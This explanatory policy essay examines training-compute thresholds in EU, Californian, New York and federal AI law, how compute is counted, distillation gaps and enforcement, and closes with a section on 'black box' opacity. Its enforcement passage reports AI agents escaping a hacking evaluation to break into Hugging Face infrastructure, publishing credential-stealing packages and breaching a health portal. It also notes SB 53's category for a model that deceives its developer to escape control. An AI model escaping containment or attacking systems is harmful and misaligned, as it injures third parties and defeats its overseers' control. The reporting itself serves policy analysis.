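The formula applies only to *dense* models, which use every weight to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, so entering their total number of weights in the formula would overstate the compute.

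The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 20,000 of these chips would need about six weeks to train the imaginary model with 400 billion weights.

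The same method shows how much effort each legal threshold represents. The figures below use the Commission's values for the H100 and assume a chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 56,000 | under 6 hours | about $110,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million | 23 days | about $11 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | nearly 8 months | about $110 million |

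The argument that a compute threshold spares small developers is strong at 10^26 operations, weaker at 10^25, and does not hold at 10^23, which a university department could afford. It also weakens as chips become faster and each operation becomes cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, less than a third of the rate of its successor, the H100.

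The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25 without breaking the rules. This tolerance is sensible for a filter, since nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25, but it is less suitable for a threshold that can lead to fines.

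### Where the numbers came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered law through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a few months after Anderljung and colleagues had offered it as an example. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a critique published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The order's general threshold therefore applied only to future models, which suited officials who wanted warning of the next generation.

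The Center for Data Innovation objects that the definitions built on such numbers have "no strong technical basis", and it is right that nobody had found that danger begins at 10^26. But a filter only has to sit somewhat below the point where danger begins, while leaving out most harmless models. The difficulty for the drafters was that nobody knew where that point was. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that a low threshold might cover too much and a high one too little. American legislators still went on copying 10^26 into bills for nearly three years, and by then at least one model had reached it.

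The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A hundred H100 chips could reach it in a little over three weeks. Cost would have kept few developers below it, so it relied mostly on the subject of the training data to limit which models it covered. Compute and the subject of the training data together were a closer proxy for what officials feared than compute alone. As the last section described, later American drafters kept the general threshold and dropped this one.

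The EU's threshold of 10^25 also dates from 2023, when its institutions reached political agreement on the AI Act. It is a tenth of the American figure, but the gap is smaller than it sounds because the compute used for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The EU attached heavier duties to its threshold than the US did, but it also gave developers a way to contest the result.

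The origin of the EU's other threshold, 10^23 for general-purpose models, is better documented. A recital in the AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission wanted a single figure that reflected both size and data, so it used compute, which is roughly proportional to their product. Officials then looked up how much compute developers had used to train models of about that size.

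The European Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 floating-point operations and then raised it to 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation paper with the final text. The threshold rose because the Commission changed its sample of reference models, not because it had new evidence about what such models can do. Academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained several of the original models only for research, and the Commission removed these after deciding that they did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The higher threshold exempted many small developers.

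The eight models in the final sample, which the guidelines describe but do not name, range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most weights, 3.8 billion, used the least compute and falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million weights, too few to count under the recital, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which put it above the threshold. The recital and the guidelines would therefore give opposite results for both models, although the Commission wrote the guidelines to explain the recital. The exceptions in the guidelines reduce the effect of this mismatch.

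The EU threshold for general-purpose models happens to equal the American threshold for biology models, 10^23 operations. The American order used it to identify specialised models that might help someone make a weapon, while the EU guidelines use it to identify models general enough to need documentation and a copyright policy. A phrase such as "a 10^23 model" therefore has no fixed legal meaning.

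Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission based this rule on EU product rules, under which a product with important changes can count as a new one. It chose a fraction over a fixed amount to treat companies that modify large and small models alike, since retraining a large model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that only exceptional modifications will meet the test.

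A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used must take a third of the relevant legal threshold as its limit instead. Suppose a company adapts the imaginary model above, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it knows or can estimate this figure, it can use up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP before the duties apply. If not, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier therefore has a good reason to ask for the original figure, though the developer has no obvious reason to share it.

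Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that listed training compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI".

### Which computing counts

A compute threshold requires a decision about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, called pre-training. Scaling laws describe that stage, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and Heim and Koessler saw little point in repeating the count each time. But they also cited estimates that this later work, which adds little to the compute count, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

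Their reasoning is now dated, because since late 2024 developers have put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. Drafters have taken this into account in the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced in July 2026 requires developers to include reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and "other substantial modification" when they count the computing power used.

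The European Commission goes further for models that might carry systemic risk. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate private *synthetic data*, which is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of others, it has to count the compute used to make each of them.

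The Commission leaves out some things that a literal reading of "all" might include:

- safety tests and other diagnostic work;
- experiments that improve a model only because people learned something from them;
- synthetic data that anyone can obtain;
- the training of a larger model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation.

Excluding safety tests is right, because a company that tested its model more thoroughly would otherwise move closer to the threshold. The exclusion for distillation is much harder to defend.

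Two laws with the same threshold could treat the same model differently if they count different kinds of computing. Suppose a developer uses computing power equal to 70% of the threshold on pre-training, 20% on reinforcement learning and 15% on generating private synthetic data. The model reaches 70% on Heim and Koessler's count, which includes only the pre-training. It probably reaches 90% under the wording of the FRONTIER Act, although a regulator might argue that generating the data was part of the "original training run". It reaches 105% on the Commission's count, which includes all three, and so crosses the threshold.

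In the United States, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count "integer or floating-point operations", which covers two ways that chips represent numbers. The presumption in *Article 51* of the EU AI Act depends only on floating-point operations. Most training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler noted that this could change, and a developer that switched to integer operations might then argue that they did not count in Europe. The Commission has dealt with a related problem by counting low-precision operations, which are faster and less exact, the same as any others.

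### A fixed line or a presumption

In California, showing that a model above the threshold is harmless or out of date does not help its developer. During training, the test is how much computing power the developer "intends to use", according to the copy of the code published by Counsel Stack.

The EU Act creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that stands unless the affected party disproves it. According to the European Commission, a developer estimates its total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the developer must report the figure to the Commission within two weeks and explain how it calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total throughout the model's development.

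Along with the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the developer can support with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. Safety measures do not help its case, because the Commission holds that a model still poses a risk even if it has good safeguards against it. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, and end if it accepts the argument. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate the model later under its separate powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

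This is close to the arrangement that Heim and Koessler had in mind. Compute triggers the inquiry, and evidence about the model can end it. The Commission can also act on a model below the threshold, so it can correct mistakes in both directions. In California, either kind of mistake lasts until the legislature amends the law. SB 53 requires little of smaller developers, so this matters less than it might. Covering a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer, but a dangerous model below the threshold escapes all of the law's duties.

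Because the EU's standard rises as models improve, a developer just above the 10^25 threshold has a better chance of rebutting the presumption each year, even if the threshold never changes. Rebuttals therefore partly substitute for updating the threshold, but they work for only one company at a time, and each company has to make its case at its own expense.

### Who may change the number

Heim and Koessler gave reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, as it would be if attackers became more skilled. There would be reason to raise it if closer study showed that models just above the line pose little risk, if cheaper chips brought many small companies under the rules, or if society became better defended. Since nobody can know in advance which reasons will prevail, who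 may revise the number, and in which direction, matters as much as the number itself.

| Text | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023, since revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology models | Duty to report to the government | Commerce Department, by writing its own test |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | European Commission, up or down |
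| EU guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | Indication that a model is general-purpose | European Commission, by revising the guidelines |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Frontier model, with no rebuttal | The legislature |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | 10^26 | Compulsory government testing | Congress, if the Energy Secretary proposes it |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | 10^26 | Frontier model, with no rebuttal | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

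The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal puts the tightest limits on delegating power. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, according to Biometric Update. SB 53 leaves the computing threshold to the legislature and provides for a yearly reassessment.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced required the Commerce official to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide "whether an increase is warranted". Ruling out a decrease added little except a risk that the law would cover too few models. Legislators may not want an unelected official to extend the law to companies that planned their training on the understanding that it did not cover them. But the bill already protected companies from surprises, since any change would have taken effect at least 180 days after publication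 and applied only to later obligations.

The Commission can raise or lower its threshold by *delegated act*, a regulation that amends the less essential parts of an EU law. In February 2026 its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although outside experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in August, when the Commission's power to fine began. Bertuzzi sees a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. Being able to change the threshold quickly is of limited use to the Commission if it expects complaints about every change.

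The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to drop the fixed compute threshold and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That definition would measure something much closer to what lawmakers care about. But it would also bring back the problem that led them to use compute, because developers wouldn't know whether the law covered a model until they had trained it.

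## Have compute thresholds caught the right models?

Whether a compute threshold catches the right models depends on what lawmakers wanted to regulate. A fixed threshold meant for only the leading models of the day covers too many as training runs grow. If lawmakers wanted to cover every model that could help someone cause a disaster, it misses some of them as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute.

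Algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take roughly 2 × 10^25 in December 2026. A threshold tied to a fixed level of ability would therefore have to fall by about 40% a year, while one tied to the largest training runs would have to rise more than fourfold a year on the trend that the research group Epoch AI measured. LawAI warned California's policy advisers that a threshold could cover models that no longer matter while missing others that do.

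### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, had identified 33 published models at or above 10^25 operations. Twelve developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19. Only two had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26: Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could have been on either side of the threshold. For several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI thought training had probably passed 10^25 but gave no figure. By December 2026 the leading models were at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

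The forecasts that critics of the thresholds quote come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper first projects the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, the computing each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest as they have been since 2010, with a few close to it and many far below. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will publish each year, draws that many models at random from this distribution, and counts those above the threshold. It repeats this for three scenarios.

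| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment stalls | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028, three to nine times as many as Epoch AI found in mid-2025.

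The Center for Data Innovation treats the rising count as proof of over-inclusion and calls the result "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The count partly supports this criticism. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 of the models published in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the computing of that year's largest, so most of the models above 10^26 would be well behind the leaders and not "frontier" in the ordinary sense. But a model that trails the leaders in 2030 may still be far more capable than anything that worried Congress in 2023, and a law about weapons ought to cover every model that can help someone make one, even if there are 235 of them.

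The number of models is also a poor guide to the burden on companies. A dozen developers made the 33 models, and SB 53 reserves its costliest duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. But Epoch AI counted each new training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it were a single entry. SB 53 requires a published report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), so one entry in the forecast could require several reports.

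The kinds of models on the European side are better evidence of over-inclusion. Three of the 33 are video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo). If the estimates are right, EU law presumes that they carry systemic risk, because the Commission's rule of thumb treats large text-to-video models as general-purpose. A video generator can help deceive people, but it is unlikely to help with virology. The developer can contest the presumption at its own expense.

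### What outsiders can measure

Epoch AI's count also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's compute calculations. Where a developer has published the size of its model and its data, or its chips and the length of the training run, Epoch AI used much the same formulas as the European Commission. Most leading companies publish neither. For language models without these figures, Epoch AI fitted a curve to known training compute and standard benchmark scores, then used it to estimate compute from a model's scores.

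Epoch AI tested its method for estimating training compute by hiding figures it already knew. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, and the 90% range for the error ran from 1.1 to 5. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI listed 22 other models that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it.

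The Commission allows developers a 30% error in their own compute estimates. Outsiders working from benchmark scores cannot come close to that accuracy, so a regulator that suspects a company of miscounting needs records from the company or its cloud provider. Heim and Koessler's argument that others can verify compute holds only for those with access to such records. It is almost impossible for journalists, rival companies and most researchers to check whether a model has crossed the threshold when its compute is within a few multiples of it.

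### How a model below the line can match one above it

Three developments have made training compute a weaker predictor of a model's ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually complete figures in 2024 and 2025, and its models illustrate all three.

Developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations by cleaning the training data, improving the method that adjusts the weights, or building a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula, applied to the active weights, gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

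DeepSeek then trained V3 further with reinforcement learning to produce R1, which it released in January 2025. It put the cost of this extra stage at $294,000, which at $2 per chip-hour would add less than a tenth to the total. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, DeepSeek reported a score of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI lists o1 among the models that it believes passed 10^25, so the two models were probably on opposite sides of the European threshold despite their similar scores. A mathematics exam is a narrow measure and weak evidence about weapons or hacking, but the Commission also accepts benchmark scores as evidence from developers that want to rebut the presumption.

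In distillation, a developer records the answers of a strong model (the teacher) to a large number of questions, then trains a smaller model (the student) to produce the same answers. The teacher learned to solve problems by trial and error over an enormous number of attempts, but the student only has to imitate the successful ones. The student's compute count does not include the operations used to train the teacher, because they belong to a different model.

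DeepSeek compared two ways of further training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which by the same formula had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. After reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 72.6%. Even if each example ran to 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of what the starting model had used. The weaker and stronger models would therefore look almost the same when measured against a compute threshold.

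The Center for Data Innovation groups distillation with *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely, and *pruning*, which deletes some of them. But distillation differs legally, because SB 53 counts the original training run along with any later modifications by the developer. A company that prunes its own frontier model therefore still has a frontier model, while a distilled student can begin as a separate model with its own compute count. Of the three, distillation is the gap in the statute. Quantization and pruning matter mainly to people who want to run a large model on cheap hardware.

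A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes roughly two operations per active weight, so longer output uses more computing. This computing doesn't count towards a training threshold, because the weights don't change while the model runs.

In May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%. The new version used about 23,000 tokens on an average question, up from about 12,000. By the rule of two operations per weight, that is a rise from about 9 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^15 operations per question. The new version started from the same pre-training run but received further training, so longer answers account for only part of the gain. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores, because the relationship between the two may no longer hold.

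The computing a model uses to produce answers is the hardest of the three for lawmakers to count. A developer can state how much computing it used for training, but the amount used for answers depends on each customer's settings and budget, so a law could count it only by regulating use.

### The clause New York wrote and removed

The original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have closed part of the distillation gap. Governor Hochul asked for changes after lobbying by technology companies, and she signed the original bill in December 2025 once legislators had agreed to amend it the following year. In March 2026 the legislature removed the $5 million distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, and adopted California's language.

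The two deletions moved the law's scope in opposite directions. Dropping the cost test widened it because the test, like the one in SB 1047, would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour it would have excluded almost nothing, but at $1 it would have exempted runs of up to about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The cost test was an additional condition for coverage, though the Reason Foundation mistakenly described it as an additional way for a model to fall under the bill.

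Dropping the distillation clause narrowed the scope. The clause's $5 million threshold equaled about 4.5 × 10^24 operations at the same price, so models distilled from frontier models using between that amount and 10^26 operations are no longer covered. A company that spent $30 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one would have had duties for the smaller model under the first text. It now has none for that model, though it may still have duties for others.

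The clause would have missed the Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, because R1 was itself trained with far less than 10^26 operations. The $5 million floor had a sensible purpose, to avoid regulating a firm that spent a few hundred dollars distilling someone else's model for its own use, but many useful distillations cost far less than $5 million. New York gave up this partial remedy to match California's definition, so companies have only one definition to check in both states.

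### Enforcement so far

In Europe, most of the large developers accepted the rules for systemic-risk models by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The signatories in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that refuse to sign must still meet their duties under the Act. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that signatories can count on "increased trust".

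The most revealing test of the thresholds was an accident in July 2026. During an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the roughly 1,200 AI agents involved, 700 took part in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

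LawAI doubts that the Act clearly required the report, for reasons unrelated to compute. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", but legislators defined that term for AI systems before they added the rules on models. The definition covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and in this part of the Act "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, so Sol's involvement gave a firmer basis for reporting than the internal model could have.

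OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some built to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The compute threshold settled which models were in scope, but a company plainly above it could still be unsure whether it had to report an incident, because nobody had adapted the definition of a reportable incident for models.

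California's SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its compute threshold determines whether a developer must report an accident. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. But the duty covers only incidents involving a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI points out that public information does not confirm whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold. If it took 9 × 10^25 operations, its involvement in an incident would not have triggered the reporting duty, even though OpenAI is one of the largest AI developers in the world.

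Crossing the compute threshold would not have been enough either. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. Another category requires harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which a developer can dispute in good faith. Breaking into another company's servers may fit none of these categories. State executive order N-9-26 has since directed officials to recommend a wider definition that would include incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

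LawAI wants California to attach the reporting duty to the developer. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations would then have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including small, unreleased and partly trained ones. Regulators would still use compute to identify the companies worth watching, for which it works fairly well, but no longer to decide whether a particular accident matters. The duty would also cover a company that distils its own large model into a small one, but not a different company that distils the same model from outside.

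### Raising the number, and the quarrel over 10^25

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of covered models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it is the simplest response, and developers could still plan around the new number. But if California raised its threshold to 10^27 to keep up with the leading models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 would both fall outside the law by Epoch AI's estimates, even though they would be as capable as before. A long list of covered models is not by itself a reason to raise the threshold.

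Anthropic's proposals, by contrast, provoked an argument in October 2026 about which companies a low compute threshold would cover. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, predicted that the company's draft bill would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley, although he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St. EconoTimes reported that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, and that Sacks argued on 30 November that the rules would protect the leading companies because large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

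The draft grew out of a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Under the framework, a developer is covered only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up could train such a model for about $11 million at the rental price used earlier and remain outside until it passed one of the two financial tests. Sacks's objection is therefore weak against such a rule where start-ups are concerned, but his point about what will happen "eventually" is stronger. As chips become cheaper, almost any big software company will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and coverage will then depend on the financial tests. The rule would cover large AI businesses, including some nowhere near the frontier.

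Anthropic's public reply mostly addressed other complaints. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language and answered criticisms about its limits on state law, the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model, its risk thresholds, and updates. These "risk thresholds" are amounts of harm taken from California law, not amounts of compute. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply and attacks it from the side of those who want stricter rules. Cimino promised new wording on state law, which *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported as a response to safety advocates.

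The closest answer to Sacks came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an earlier round of the same dispute. In August he wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller competitors, and noted that many of the regulations it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or spending level, as Fortune (2026) reported. The two men were partly arguing about different parts of one rule, since Sacks quoted its low compute figure while Amodei relied on its generous financial exemptions.

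### Money, capability and designation

Financial tests are easy to check, because companies already keep accounts and outsiders can audit them. They also allow a lower compute threshold without burdening universities. SB 53's heaviest duties depend on revenue alone, so they miss a laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing. Anthropic's version would cover that laboratory through its spending test. But financial tests measure a company's size, and a small team can make a dangerous model. R1 would have fallen outside the framework whatever DeepSeek earned or spent, because training it took fewer than 10^25 operations. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

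Senator Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Providers would have to give the federal government access to covered models for testing, but would not need its approval before release. Capability is the right thing to measure, because a model like R1 could not fall outside the definition just because it took little compute to train.

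Someone has to run the capability tests, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason not to try very hard. A model can fail a hacking test because it cannot hack, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because the testers gave it poor tools. The EU's code of practice therefore calls for results from the model "fully elicited", meaning after a serious effort to bring out everything it can do. Such a test takes time and skilled people, and it can only be done after training. Warner's limited requirement suits a capability test better than a licensing law would, since a provider would lose only some access, not its product, if the test were wrong.

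A regulator could handle exceptions by designating individual models. The European Commission can designate models below the 10^25 threshold, and this is the only such power in force that could cover a cheap but highly capable model like R1, provided the Commission notices it. Anthropic's framework asks for safeguards against "overbroad discretion" wherever an agency adjusts the criteria, but it also recommends a review at least once a year. Hashim objected that the leaked draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. Under that text, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

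No single measure covers the gaps left by the others, so a workable rule would combine them. It would use compute or spending to identify companies, require incident reporting for all their models, and let a regulator add an unusual model from another developer after testing it. The EU can already add models this way, and LawAI has proposed the incident reporting requirement for California. Each addition would require more judgement, and lawmakers had liked compute thresholds because they required none.

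### California's review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it stopped taking public comments for them in June 2026. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and the Reason Foundation doubts that it will act on the department's advice often enough to keep up with the technology.

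SB 53 requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. The department must also take advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, and prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Compute does well as a simple measure that can be applied before training, and it is easier to verify than a capability test if outsiders can see the developer's records. These criteria do not mention distillation or the compute a model uses when answering, although the department must also assess recent technical developments.

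National Law Review expects the definitions to expand. But the department has to advise on keeping "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which ordinarily means the most advanced models, not the most dangerous. With leading models near 10^27, a literal reading supports a higher threshold, which would cover fewer models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California still has to make. If the department follows the word "frontier", the law will stop covering models that could still do the harm it describes. To keep them covered, the department will have to follow the law's definition of catastrophic risk and recommend including models that nobody in the industry would call frontier.

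## What did "black box" mean when it entered AI law?

Lawmakers took up the phrase "black box" because they feared that nobody could look inside an AI system, so a person who was denied a loan or injured would never find out why. Compute thresholds address a different concern, since they let a regulator choose which models to examine without looking inside any of them.

Engineers use "black box" for a device they study only through its inputs and outputs. Many other people think first of an aircraft's flight recorder, which has nearly the opposite purpose because it helps investigators learn what went wrong. The engineers' meaning broadened when the term entered AI policy. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, says the phrase implies both a lack of transparency and an inability to understand how the tool works. Those are separate problems, since a company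 can keep a simple formula secret or disclose one that people can't understand.

### One refused loan, three obstacles

Suppose a lender refuses Ana a loan using a scorecard that anyone could work out by hand. Each applicant starts with 100 points, loses 30 for a missed payment and 15 for a recent change of address, and needs 60 to pass. Ana scores 55, but she cannot check the result because the lender keeps the scorecard secret. If the lender disclosed it, she could check her score in a minute, and she might discover that the lender had recorded a move she never made.

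Now suppose the lender publishes everything, but its model consists of 2,000 decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and the model adds up the results. Ana can download the trees and still not understand why she was refused. She needs a technical explanation of which facts lowered her score and what change would have got her the loan.

In the last version, a manager only copies the computer's answer, then signs a letter to Ana that doesn't mention a score. The scorecard might be simple and even public, but Ana has no reason to ask for it. She needs to be told that a computer system took part in the decision.

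None of these remedies can replace the others. Ana will not learn why she failed from 2,000 published trees, and being told that a secret scorecard exists will not let her check the sum. Even a good explanation service does not help someone who doesn't know there is anything to explain.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, drew a similar distinction, with credit scoring among the examples. Burrell separated opacity that comes from corporate or state secrecy, from technical illiteracy, and from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Burrell therefore splits complexity into systems that an expert could explain to Ana and systems that experts can't explain either. But all three kinds concern how a system works, so they leave out the case where Ana doesn't know that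 the system exists.

Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) points out that a technically accurate account can be as opaque to the law as a true black box. A list of a model's weights may satisfy its developer but mean nothing to a judge. Opacity can also change over time, since it may be possible to explain a result after it has caused damage even if nobody could have predicted it. Judges applying a duty to "black-box systems" would have to decide how opaque a system must be, to whom, and when.

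### What anyone can read inside a model

A scorecard is its own explanation. A computer can reproduce every step of a model made of 2,000 decision trees, but a person needs a summary, and somebody has to choose how to make it.

Suppose the trees give 100 points to an applicant with a clean record, 95 to one who has recently moved, 80 to one who has missed a payment, and 40 to one who has done both. The pass mark is 60. Ana has done both and fails. One common method, Shapley values, comes from game theory. It adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the drop that each one causes:

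| Order | Drop from the move | Drop from the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Move first | 5 | 55 |
| Missed payment first | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 22.5 | 37.5 |

The averages add up to the 60 points that Ana lost. A lender that reported only the main reason would name the missed payment. But without the move, Ana would have scored 80 and got the loan, so the summary is accurate but leaves out something she would want to know.

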